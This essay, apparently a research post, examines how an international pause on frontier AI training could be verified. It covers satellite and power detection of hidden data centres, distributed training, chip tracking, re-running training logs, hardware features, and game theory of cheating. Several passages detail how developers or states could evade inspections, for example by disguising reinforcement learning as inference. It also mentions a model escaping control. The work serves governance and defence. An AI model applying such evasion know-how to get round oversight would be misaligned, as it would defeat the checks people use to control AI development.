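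Enforcement can be divided into three problems. Inspectors must prevent escape from control, which means making sure the chips they monitor aren't used for anything forbidden. They must prevent uncontrolled acquisition by following every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. And they must detect hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that nobody declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten then ask what happens to each as a violation requires less computing. Monitoring known chips costs more but still works, because inspectors check them one by one and can switch off a whole site if in doubt. Tracking new chips remains feasible while so few factories can make them. Finding hidden chips gets much harder, because a small data centre looks like an ordinary building. They estimate that this search stops working below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to conceal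 the site.

Cooling equipment can reveal a large data centre. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents might cover only 2,000 square metres yet need large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

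The other support is a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite pictures. In his sample, it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The largest site it missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

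Satellite images give clues to a data centre's heat and power use rather than its computing capacity, and newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch expects the Omaha site to grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts to 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At the 2028 efficiency, a 10-megawatt data centre would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. Unless detection improves, the computing capacity that fits below the satellite detection limit will therefore roughly double in two years.

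Electricity records could provide a separate check where the utility cooperates, because a data centre, unlike an office, draws power steadily day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. There are perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. With so many sites, the 20 challenge inspections a year in MIRI's draft treaty would be of little use unless something else had already narrowed the search.

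All this assumes an honest or careless operator. A state could disguise a data centre as another industrial plant, put it underground or generate its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The upper figure matters more for a pause, because a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in 145 days.

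### Better algorithms and smaller sites

With only 10,000 chips, the same run would take 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years. Someone would probably notice in that time, and the hardware might not last. But training methods are likely to improve in the meantime. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to lower the limit a treaty has to enforce, without saying how fast. If efficiency tripled every year, the times would be:

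| H100-equivalents | Today's methods | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145,000 | 100 days | 33 days | 11 days | 4 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 48 days | 16 days | 5 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 16 months | 161 days | 54 days |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 13 years | 4.4 years | 18 months |

After two years of such progress, a data centre near the limit of what satellites can find could train a model equal to Grok 4 in a little over five months.

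A patient cheat would not start a four-year run at once. If *T* is the time the run would take with today's methods, *g* the yearly gain in efficiency and *w* the years spent waiting for better ones, the model is ready after

w + T ÷ gʷ

years. With *T* = 4 and *g* = 3 the total is smallest when the operator waits about 16 months and then trains for 11, finishing in 27 months. Epoch AI has used similar reasoning to estimate how long a training run can sensibly last. So if inspectors could find every site with more than 10,000 chips and none below, that would delay a hidden Grok 4 by a little over two years.

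These results are sensitive to how fast efficiency grows. If it grew by only 50% a year, then after two years 10,000 chips would still need 21 months to complete the run. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers test new methods by training models with them. The hidden model would also only match one from 2025. Overtaking the frontier of late 2026 would take longer, in proportion to how much more computing the newer models used.

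The choice of limit makes an even larger difference. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban large training runs, one above 10²⁴ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷. Ten thousand H100s at the speed assumed here would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight years, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁴ in three days. A government that wants a low limit for safety must therefore be able to find much smaller data centres.

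### Training spread over many sites

Developers prefer to train in one place because the chips exchange a lot of data, usually after every batch. In distributed training, separate groups of chips work on different parts of the data and combine their results over slower connections. This is somewhat less efficient but removes the need for one enormous building.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected cheats to train this way once large runs were illegal. They gave a 5,000-chip site as an example of one that could take part. If no efficiency were lost, 29 such sites would do the work of the 145,000-chip data centre. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to be reliable.

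Having many sites also gives the searchers many chances. If each site independently has a probability *p* of being found, the chance of finding at least one of *n* sites is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 29 sites and a 10% chance of finding each, searchers have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the chance for each site is 1%, that falls to 25%. The searchers' real odds may be worse, because a disguise that works at one site would probably work at the others. Splitting the run also means that data which would have stayed inside one building has to travel between sites. Signals intelligence could look for this traffic, though the operator could try to mask it.

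MIRI changed its draft treaty in April 2026 because of this problem. The earlier draft defined a cluster by its computing speed and required owners to register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. It already banned linking small clusters for a forbidden run. But as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains, an owner caught with an unregistered cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger.

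MIRI added a memory limit, so a cluster also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI used a simulator it built to estimate that this change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many locations. The run would need tens of thousands of locations, each with technicians coming and going, and MIRI concludes that it would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret.

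The conclusion is reasonable for a network of such tiny clusters. But the simulator extrapolates from published experiments to untried scales, and MIRI had not released the full study when it announced the change. The new definition also does little about the 29 sites in the earlier example. Each would have been far above the registration limit under the old wording too, and a state willing to hide them would not register them. Inspectors would still have to find the buildings or trace the chips.

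### Chip records and informers

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the few factories that make them rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors at Votkinsk took a similar approach, checking missiles at the factory gate because the missiles would have been hard to count once dispersed.

The records for existing chips have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold can be traced to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that investigators could trace all but about a million of these, which is seven times the number in the 100-day run. The true figure depends on how hard governments look, and nobody supposes that all the missing chips are in one place.

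Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The Chinese government could probably find many of them if it joined a treaty and wanted to. If it did not want to, American investigators would have to trace a large number of chips sold through dealers whose business was hiding where they went.

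In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list five ways a government could look for undeclared sites without the other side's permission: remote sensing, energy monitoring, checking customs data for unexplained chip imports, tracking large hardware payments through banks, and encouraging insiders to talk. They give a precedent for each method and a way to evade it. They expect the methods to work best in combination, because one may expose a site that another misses.

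Whistleblowers may be the most useful, since they can report what a data centre is computing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial offences a reward of 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case described by Wasil and colleagues, three whistleblowers at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million. A secret training run would involve engineers who know what frontier training looks like, and many of them would have friends at laboratories that had stopped.

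A bank employee in New York risks much less by speaking up than an engineer at a secret state laboratory, whose government can isolate its staff and punish their families. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person, so that inspectors do not have to wait for someone to find a safe way to call. But the interviewers would need a list of staff, and a government could leave its secret team off it. Small sites also have fewer people who might talk.

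Other intelligence methods are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. Sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, even underground, but someone has to place them nearby. If a run takes place at one site, nearly all its distinctive network traffic stays there. Officials would need a tip, a missing shipment of chips or an odd electricity bill to know where to look.

### Which comparison holds

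A data centre big enough for today's frontier training runs is no easier to hide than a missile silo. One that draws 200 megawatts costs billions of dollars and shows up in satellite pictures, planning files and the electricity supply. A country with no such sites that secretly built one would be about as likely to be discovered as one that dug new silos.

Favaro and Clark's comparison is sound, though, for the training run, which is what they wrote about. Outsiders who find a silo know what it is for, but if they find a data centre, they know only how much training it could do. Runs spread across small or disguised sites are more like mobile missiles, which SALT I left out and the INF Treaty dealt with by sending inspectors. This resemblance will grow as training becomes more efficient. A banned missile was also useless if it could never leave its hiding place, whereas a hidden data centre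 can do all its work without moving.

Researchers could measure how small a data centre has to be to escape notice. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to get around a verification scheme while others try to catch it. In such an exercise, governments could choose data centres of about 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, disguise some of them, and give a search team satellite images, customs records and grid data, but no list of sites. The team would have 100 days, the length of the training run in the example.

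The test would need many more sites than the four small ones in Clymer's sample. If the searchers found all 30 disguised data centres of a given size, the governments could be 95% confident of finding at least 90% of sites that size. If the searchers succeeded with sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents, even a training run spread over a few dozen sites would be hard to keep secret for long. If they often missed disguised sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, a pause would have to rely on chip records and on inspectors with the right to enter.

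## Can forbidden training be told apart from ordinary computing?

Even if inspectors found every large data centre and could enter all of them, they could not tell from the machines whether a site was training a forbidden model. The chips, power supply, engineers and much of the software would be the same if the site were serving customers or simulating the weather. This is why Favaro and Clark counted general-purpose inputs among the obstacles to a pause.

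Negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The talks failed to produce a full ban, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, an essay in the defence journal War on the Rocks. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

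### Distinguishability and integration

Arms control researchers Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe trace much of the difficulty to two properties of a technology: how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones (distinguishability), and how deeply it is embedded in civilian life (integration). For a training pause, an outsider would need to tell forbidden uses from permitted ones.

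When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely to tell whether an activity is forbidden. When integration is high, they have to inspect many ordinary workplaces, which hold secrets unrelated to the agreement. A government might accept one of these burdens, letting foreigners examine a few isolated sites in detail or look briefly at many sites if that were enough. Agreements tend to fail when distinguishability is low and integration is high, because inspectors then need to look closely at the places with the most secrets to reveal.

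Missiles in silos are easy to distinguish from civilian technology and barely integrated into the civilian economy. Satellites could do most of the counting, and an inspector who visited a silo would learn little about the rest of the Soviet economy. Biotechnology is hard to distinguish and closely integrated. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system, though the technology is not the only cause. Daley points out that disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls also contributed to the failure of negotiations to create one.

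Daley thinks AI clusters fall between these cases. The building resembles a silo because it is large, fixed and uses a lot of power. Its use is more like the fermenter's, because one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Integration is also rising as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI models. This will make it more disruptive to switch off a cluster whenever inspectors cannot tell what it is doing, as the MIRI treaty would require.

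But forbidden AI training should be easier to detect than forbidden biology research in one respect, because it is so much larger. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A company would find it hard to hide training on that scale by claiming that all its chips were doing something else. If it claimed to be serving customers, inspectors could ask to see the bills. If it said the chips were running its own AI agents, which have no customers, it would have to explain what so many agents had produced.

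How easily inspectors can tell forbidden training from ordinary computing therefore depends on where an agreement sets its limit on the size of training runs. Inspectors looking only for the largest runs in the world can ignore nearly everything a data centre does. If the limit were a few hundred times lower, the forbidden runs would be lost among thousands of ordinary jobs.

### What an inspection gives away

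Andrew Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. An inspection that reveals enough to show compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis. Daley writes that a monitor at an AI cluster might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are training. A rival could use the answers to work out how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

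Better instruments may not remove this conflict. Software that can find a forbidden run in power and network data can also find other things, such as when a laboratory runs its experiments. The inspected country has to consider what future software might extract from the records its rival keeps. If it therefore hands over less data, doubts about its compliance grow, and the rival's politicians demand more intrusive checks. Daley fears that better monitoring technology could therefore make agreement less likely.

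The test-ban talks give some support to this. A country can weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The trick was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most helpful to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the trick would be to carry out. Neither side could settle the matter by science alone, because how much remaining risk a government should accept is not a scientific question. Anyone who wants to block an AI pause will likewise be able to describe one more way to cheat.

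Daley calls his remedy filterability. Instruments should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what the instruments collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that this could work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

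Verifying a complete halt would require less capable instruments than verifying the scheme Daley has in mind, in which both countries keep training and declare their large runs. But inspectors would still have to look for a large run on machines that hold customers' data and commercial secrets.

### Checking a declared data centre

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors must confirm that declarations of how chips are used are true, that those uses are permitted, and that no undeclared use is happening at known or hidden sites. They interviewed 18 experts and described six "layers" of verification for uses that occupy thousands of chips for months. Three layers use instruments: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national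 intelligence services and interviews with staff.

Suppose an operator declares that a cluster spent March training a small permitted model. During the run, the operator saved the model's parameters at intervals and logged the data used between snapshots. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the computation from the earlier snapshot on trusted chips, and checks whether the result matches the later one. For a 99% chance of finding at least one false interval, the inspector needs 44 random checks if a tenth of the logged intervals are false, and 459 if only a hundredth are.

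A false interval may still pass the check. The same computation can give slightly different results when repeated, so the inspector has to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheat might design code or data to exploit that tolerance. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem.

Re-running also covers only the work that the operator logged. To look for unlogged work, inspectors would use power readings to estimate the chips' total computing and compare it with the declared work. The estimate would have to be precise, because a small error could hide a forbidden run. If the operator of 100,000 H100s reported running them at 30% of their rated speed but really ran them at 40%, a secret run could use the difference, about 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 19 months, but the operator would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI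 treaty after 28 hours. Nobody can yet predict a workload's speed or power draw closely enough to detect a gap of that size.

Network taps would instead monitor the traffic between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange corrections after every batch, while chips that run a model for users can work in small separate groups. Taps that both countries have vetted could compare this traffic with the declared use. Engineers could fit some versions to existing machines, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

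A cruder method is to limit the speed of the links between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a proposal to keep traffic outside an authorised group of chips, called a pod, below 1 gigabyte a second. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full update is 1,000 gigabytes. If a whole pod had to share a single link of that speed, sending the update would take about 17 minutes, far too slow for ordinary training. But distributed training can wait longer between exchanges. The chips that trained INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative, partly because such training methods are improving quickly.

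Features inside the chip could eventually distinguish forbidden training from ordinary computing with the least error. The H100 already has counters for its operations and data traffic, but they are a weak basis for a treaty because they were designed for debugging and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware. It also has a protected mode that can attest to what it is running. In April, Ansari found that this mode did not yet work across many chips at once, which a frontier training run requires. China would also have to trust security features that an American company had designed.

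The layers that depend on people are closest to ready. Interviewers could ask several engineers separately what the cluster ran in March and compare their answers with the logs. How well this works depends on how many people know about the violation and how well they lie.

Several layers of checks help if they fail independently. Six checks that each missed half of all violations would together miss one in 64, while the three that depend on people would together miss one in eight. A state that controls the site, the staff and the police could probably defeat several at once, so the real miss rates would be higher. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that cheats could probably get around the instruments until research is much further along.

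### How ready the hardware is

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI hardware. Some appear more than once because a simple version is ready but a stronger one is not.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' usage records; classifying workloads with the operator's cooperation; power monitoring; trade data; physical inspection; refusing cloud customers; export controls; legal duties to report large runs |
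| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Classifying workloads that someone has disguised; identity checks on customers; locating chips by software; chip registries; attestation with existing commercial features; external limits on cluster size; controls on chip-making equipment |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; protected modes that attest to a workload; proof of training by re-running; a separate "guarantee processor" beside each chip; attestation that withstands a state; off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
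| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval; bandwidth limits built into chips; remote disablement that states would accept politically |

Most mechanisms usable now give information to a regulator who already has some cooperation. The ones rivals would most need for a treaty are still being researched. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so a government that started today would wait five and a half to eight years.

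Even the ratings in the top row call for some caution. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw and memory traffic. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs in a month, ten of them forbidden, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the forbidden jobs and 5% of the permitted ones. It would flag nine or ten forbidden jobs along with about 500 permitted ones, so only about one flag in fifty would be correct. Inspectors could shorten the list by starting with the largest jobs. But no one has systematically tested how these classifiers perform when an operator disguises training as something else.

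Operators who own the chips can also attack them physically. A government laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam, but could hardly do this to thousands. Ansari concludes that the hardware need not resist every attack, as long as tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find. He considers a back door added during design or manufacturing more serious, because it would be in every chip of a production run.

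### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

All these instruments would work best if training and inference looked different. But much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to attempt tasks before it can learn from them.

Inference's share of the work depends on whether one counts operations or chip time. For a model with N parameters, producing one token takes about 2 × N operations and learning from it takes about 6 × N, so if the developer learns from every attempt, inference is a quarter of the operations. Its share of chip time is larger, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. If the chips reach 5% of their rated speed when writing and 40% when learning, each token takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of time to write and 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 to learn from, so inference takes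 73% of the time. If the developer also discards three attempts in four without learning from them, inference takes 91%.

Producing the attempts and learning from them can also happen in different buildings. One site could produce the attempts and send them as text to another, where a smaller cluster does the learning and occasionally sends back new parameters. An inspector at the first site would see a model answering questions, as it would for customers. IFP's *The H20 Problem* raised the same issue about American export controls, which at the time mostly exempted Nvidia's H20 because it was best suited to inference. Developers use such chips for reinforcement learning and to generate synthetic training data, so the chips contribute directly to new frontier models.

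Inspectors can tell training from ordinary use by checking whether a model's parameters change. A model that serves customers can keep the same parameters for months, while a model in reinforcement learning changes after each round. Inspectors could calculate a short fingerprint of an approved model's parameters and check at random that the chips are running exactly that model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes approved-model rules among the options, but notes that companies' hardware and software are proprietary, which makes it hard to prove what the chips are running. The closest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

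Fingerprints would not stop a developer from using an approved model to write training data for a different one. The developer would still need a cluster elsewhere to train the second model, but it could be much smaller than one that also had to generate the data.

Inference can also make an existing model more useful without further training. If a model solves a certain problem one time in ten, and a program can recognise a right answer, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing one. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how repeated sampling, longer reasoning and software that lets models act as agents can bring a model trained below 10²⁵ FLOP to frontier-level performance. Some progress would therefore continue under a ban on training, although this does not make a forbidden run harder to detect.

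*The Closing Window* (2026) would allow unrestricted inference as long as no existing model is catastrophically dangerous. If such a model already existed, governments would have to monitor inference as well, either by looking for forbidden uses or by restricting chips to approved models. They would also have to control any small clusters that could run the model. An early pause could therefore be much less intrusive than one that began after developers had built a dangerous model.

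### A pause built into the chips

A working paper of early October 2026, by more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada, proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The aim was for the chips someone owned to show whether they could train such models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, three of the researchers, summarised the plan in the Mint article mentioned earlier, which also appeared in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*.

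Under the plan, people could go on using existing models, and the supply of chips for inference could keep growing. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict certain operations that training needs. They could also block any model that had not met agreed safety standards. Neither people nor AI systems could then use the chips to train a successor efficiently, so the restriction would also apply to recursive self-improvement.

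Chips that can run inference but not training are hard to design because both tasks consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Scher and Thiergart note that some chips sold for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, could probably be converted to training without much effort. They rate inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible within one to four years if designers deliberately make the chips bad at training. A chip that can carry out its operations only in a fixed order might meet that condition.

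The most secure version would have one model permanently written into its circuits. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), a company blog post, describes such a chip from the start-up Taalas. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, at about 17,000 tokens a second, and any change beyond a small add-on requires a new chip. Frontier models are vastly larger, so this shows only that the idea works at a small scale. Few customers want a chip that becomes obsolete with the next model, but Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to make such chips more attractive, because there would be no next frontier model for a long time.

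A chip with fixed parameters would also mostly solve the problem of reinforcement learning. Nobody could load updated parameters onto it, so it could not generate the attempts for the next round of training. An inference-only chip that accepted any model would be a much weaker safeguard, because it could generate the attempts, which is most of the work, and hidden training chips would only have to update the parameters.

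The old chips are a bigger difficulty. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been delivered by March 2026. Even if a quarter of the remaining chips went out of use each year, 1.1 million would still be working after ten years, nearly eight times as many as a 100-day training run the size of Grok 4's requires. Governments would therefore have to withdraw old chips rather than wait for them to wear out. Eichengreen and colleagues plan to phase them out once enough new chips are available, but they concede that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census.

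Until then, inspectors would have to use the instruments described above to check that the old chips were not training anything. Fithian admits that these tools are still in development and may take some time to become reliable. In the meantime, he relies on frontier runs being large enough for flawed tools to detect. That is reasonable for a run on 100,000 chips at a declared site, but less so if the limit is low enough to forbid much smaller runs.

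Eichengreen and colleagues say the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved by 50% a year, then after ten years someone could repeat the Grok 4 run in 100 days with about 2,500 H100s. If it tripled every year, they could do it in about two weeks with 16 H100s. Progress would probably be slower than that during a pause, but the claim that the pause could last a decade is still hard to defend unless the agreement also slows research.

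*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Computing power keeps growing during an ordinary pause, so the later a party starts to cheat, the less time it would need to reach the frozen frontier. In the paper's model, even if monitoring cost half as much as assumed, the parties could sustain cooperation only until about the 32nd month. The hardwired pause would address part of this problem by stopping the growth of training capacity, which is its main advantage over a pause that leaves the factories alone.

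The plan would keep some training-capable chips in "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers who need to train models for medicine or safety research could do so in a declared and transparent way. The preserves would also concentrate the remaining training chips in a few places, and a government that seized a preserve would have a head start. Eichengreen and colleagues also accept that governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly and regulate existing developers so that they could not exploit a monopoly.

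### Ideas are the hardest input to control

New training methods are harder to track than chips, which are physical objects with serial numbers. A method may be a few lines of code or an idea in an engineer's head, and permitted work can produce it by accident. For example, someone who finds a faster way to multiply matrices to serve customers more cheaply has probably made training cheaper too.

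Experiments need chips, but often very few. Scher cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100-equivalents. Eight H100s draw about as much power as an electric shower, and the MIRI treaty would not require their owner to register them.

Research limits could still help. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and several of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. Anyone trying to advance the frontier would therefore need larger tests, which are easier to notice. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people do relevant work. He guesses that if governments made that work a crime, total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls that figure speculative.

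He catalogues 28 mechanisms for verifying or supporting limits on research:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations, lie detection |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, registration of research plans, review before publication, monitored work computers |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, monitoring of what people ask models to do, approved models only |
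| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Protecting existing algorithms and data, keeping models that can do AI research out of the wrong hands |

Five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Many of the 28 have precedents, though these vary in strength. American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, but no country has ever done so. American intelligence agencies give their staff polygraph tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.

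Scher's most useful proposal is for inspectors to review the code of training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that nobody has published or declared. Inspectors would not need to catch the discovery of a new method. A team with eight hidden chips might still invent one, but it could not use the method on a large declared cluster without revealing it. This works as long as all the large clusters are under inspection, so it depends on the search for hidden sites.

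It also becomes less effective as AI systems take over research. At present a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, who can be interviewed or may inform on it. Once models can do the experts' work, it needs only the chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because they could run both the experiments and the AI researchers. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the best means of finding covert projects, and registration would help less here.

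Research limits would also be the most intrusive part of a pause. Scher acknowledges that code review before publication and monitoring software on scientists' computers could suppress legitimate work or be used for political repression. A pause of a year or two might work without research limits, but a ten-year pause probably would not.

### A demonstration that would settle the question

Daley wants experts from both sides to test monitoring systems together before governments commit to positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear testing, spending two decades developing and trying out methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI would require much shorter rounds of testing.

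A convincing trial would take place in a working commercial data centre with several thousand chips. The site would serve customers, simulate the weather and do some permitted reinforcement learning. In some weeks but not others, engineers from a frontier laboratory who knew exactly how the instruments worked would hide a forbidden run among these jobs. American and Chinese inspectors would have to identify those weeks. They should also have to detect the run early, because once someone has finished and copied the model, it is too late to prevent anything.

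A separate team would receive all the instruments' data and try to work out the operator's secrets, such as its model designs or the timing of its experiments. If the team succeeded, governments would probably reject the instruments, even if the instruments had caught every forbidden run. Frequent false alarms would also make the instruments less acceptable, since each could lead to a demand for closer inspection.

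Inference-only chips should be tested in a separate contest, with a large prize for anyone who can train a model on them. If the best entrant needed a hundred times as many chips as with ordinary hardware, a 100-day run the size of Grok 4's would take 14.5 million of them, and the design would have worked. If the best entrant needed only three times as many, the same run would take 435,000, and a large cloud company might own that many.

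If both trials succeeded, they would largely answer the objection that chips also have ordinary uses, at least for training runs above the size tested. If inspectors kept missing disguised reinforcement learning, governments that wanted a pause would have to lock chips to approved models, switch off any chips they could not check, or accept less secrecy, as Choussat and Khoja recommend, and let inspectors read the laboratories' own records.

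## How much does a developer gain by continuing while others stop?

How reliable inspections need to be depends on what a cheat could win, as a game with invented numbers shows.

### Two developers, two games

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to pause or keep training, and neither can see what the other does. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
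| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets nothing by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. They both continue and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each developer would still gain by breaking its promise.

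Now suppose a developer that continues alone may lose control of what it builds, so continuing alone is worth only 2. If B pauses, A should pause too, because 3 is better than 2. If B continues, A should still continue. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Pausing together and racing together are now both stable, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* and continuing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. A should pause if *q* is more than one half.

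In a stag hunt, a developer has reason to pause if it thinks the other is more likely than not to pause, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it gains more by continuing even if it is certain the other will pause.

Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how dangerous AI is. If continuing alone is worth 4 to a developer that keeps control and 0 to one that loses it, and *d* is the chance of losing control, the expected payoff is 4(1 − *d*). This falls below 3, the payoff when everyone pauses, once *d* exceeds 25%, and reaches 2 at 50%. An official who puts the danger at 5% therefore sees a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 50% sees a stag hunt. Trump and MIRI's leaders disagree about which game the developers are in, and so about whether to believe a rival's promise to pause.

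Both sides have to see the danger for a pause to hold. If Washington put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and Beijing put it at 50%, Washington would continue whatever Beijing did. Beijing would know this and continue too. If one government shared convincing evidence of a model escaping control, its rival would have a reason to pause and a reason to believe that the government sharing the evidence also meant to pause. Such evidence could partly replace inspections.

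RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of catastrophe at around 15–25%. If those odds applied to a lone continuer, its expected payoff, using the payoffs above, would be between 3 and 3.4, close to the border between the two games. A laboratory may also continue because it trusts itself more than its rivals. RogerDearnaley supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but 60% if someone else does. Anthropic would then make things worse by stopping alone. This is a good argument against a lone pause, but not against a joint one. Every laboratory can also believe this about itself, and if they all do, they will all continue.

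### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

Inspections can make restraint stable even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, after which both developers go back to racing and get 1 each. Cheating then yields

4(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*

while keeping the agreement yields 3. Compliance pays once *p* reaches one third, so inspectors could miss two cheats in three and still deter cheating.

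That result depends on the prize being only slightly better than a joint pause. If an undetected cheat gets *T* instead of 4, compliance pays when

*p* ≥ (*T* − 3) ÷ (*T* − 1)

Punishing cheating makes the inspectors' job easier. The last column of the table assumes that a developer caught cheating loses a further 5 to sanctions.

| Payoff of an undetected cheat | Detection needed if both go back to racing | Detection needed with sanctions |
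|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | 50% | 22% |
| 7 | 67% | 36% |
| 11 | 80% | 53% |
| 21 | 90% | 72% |
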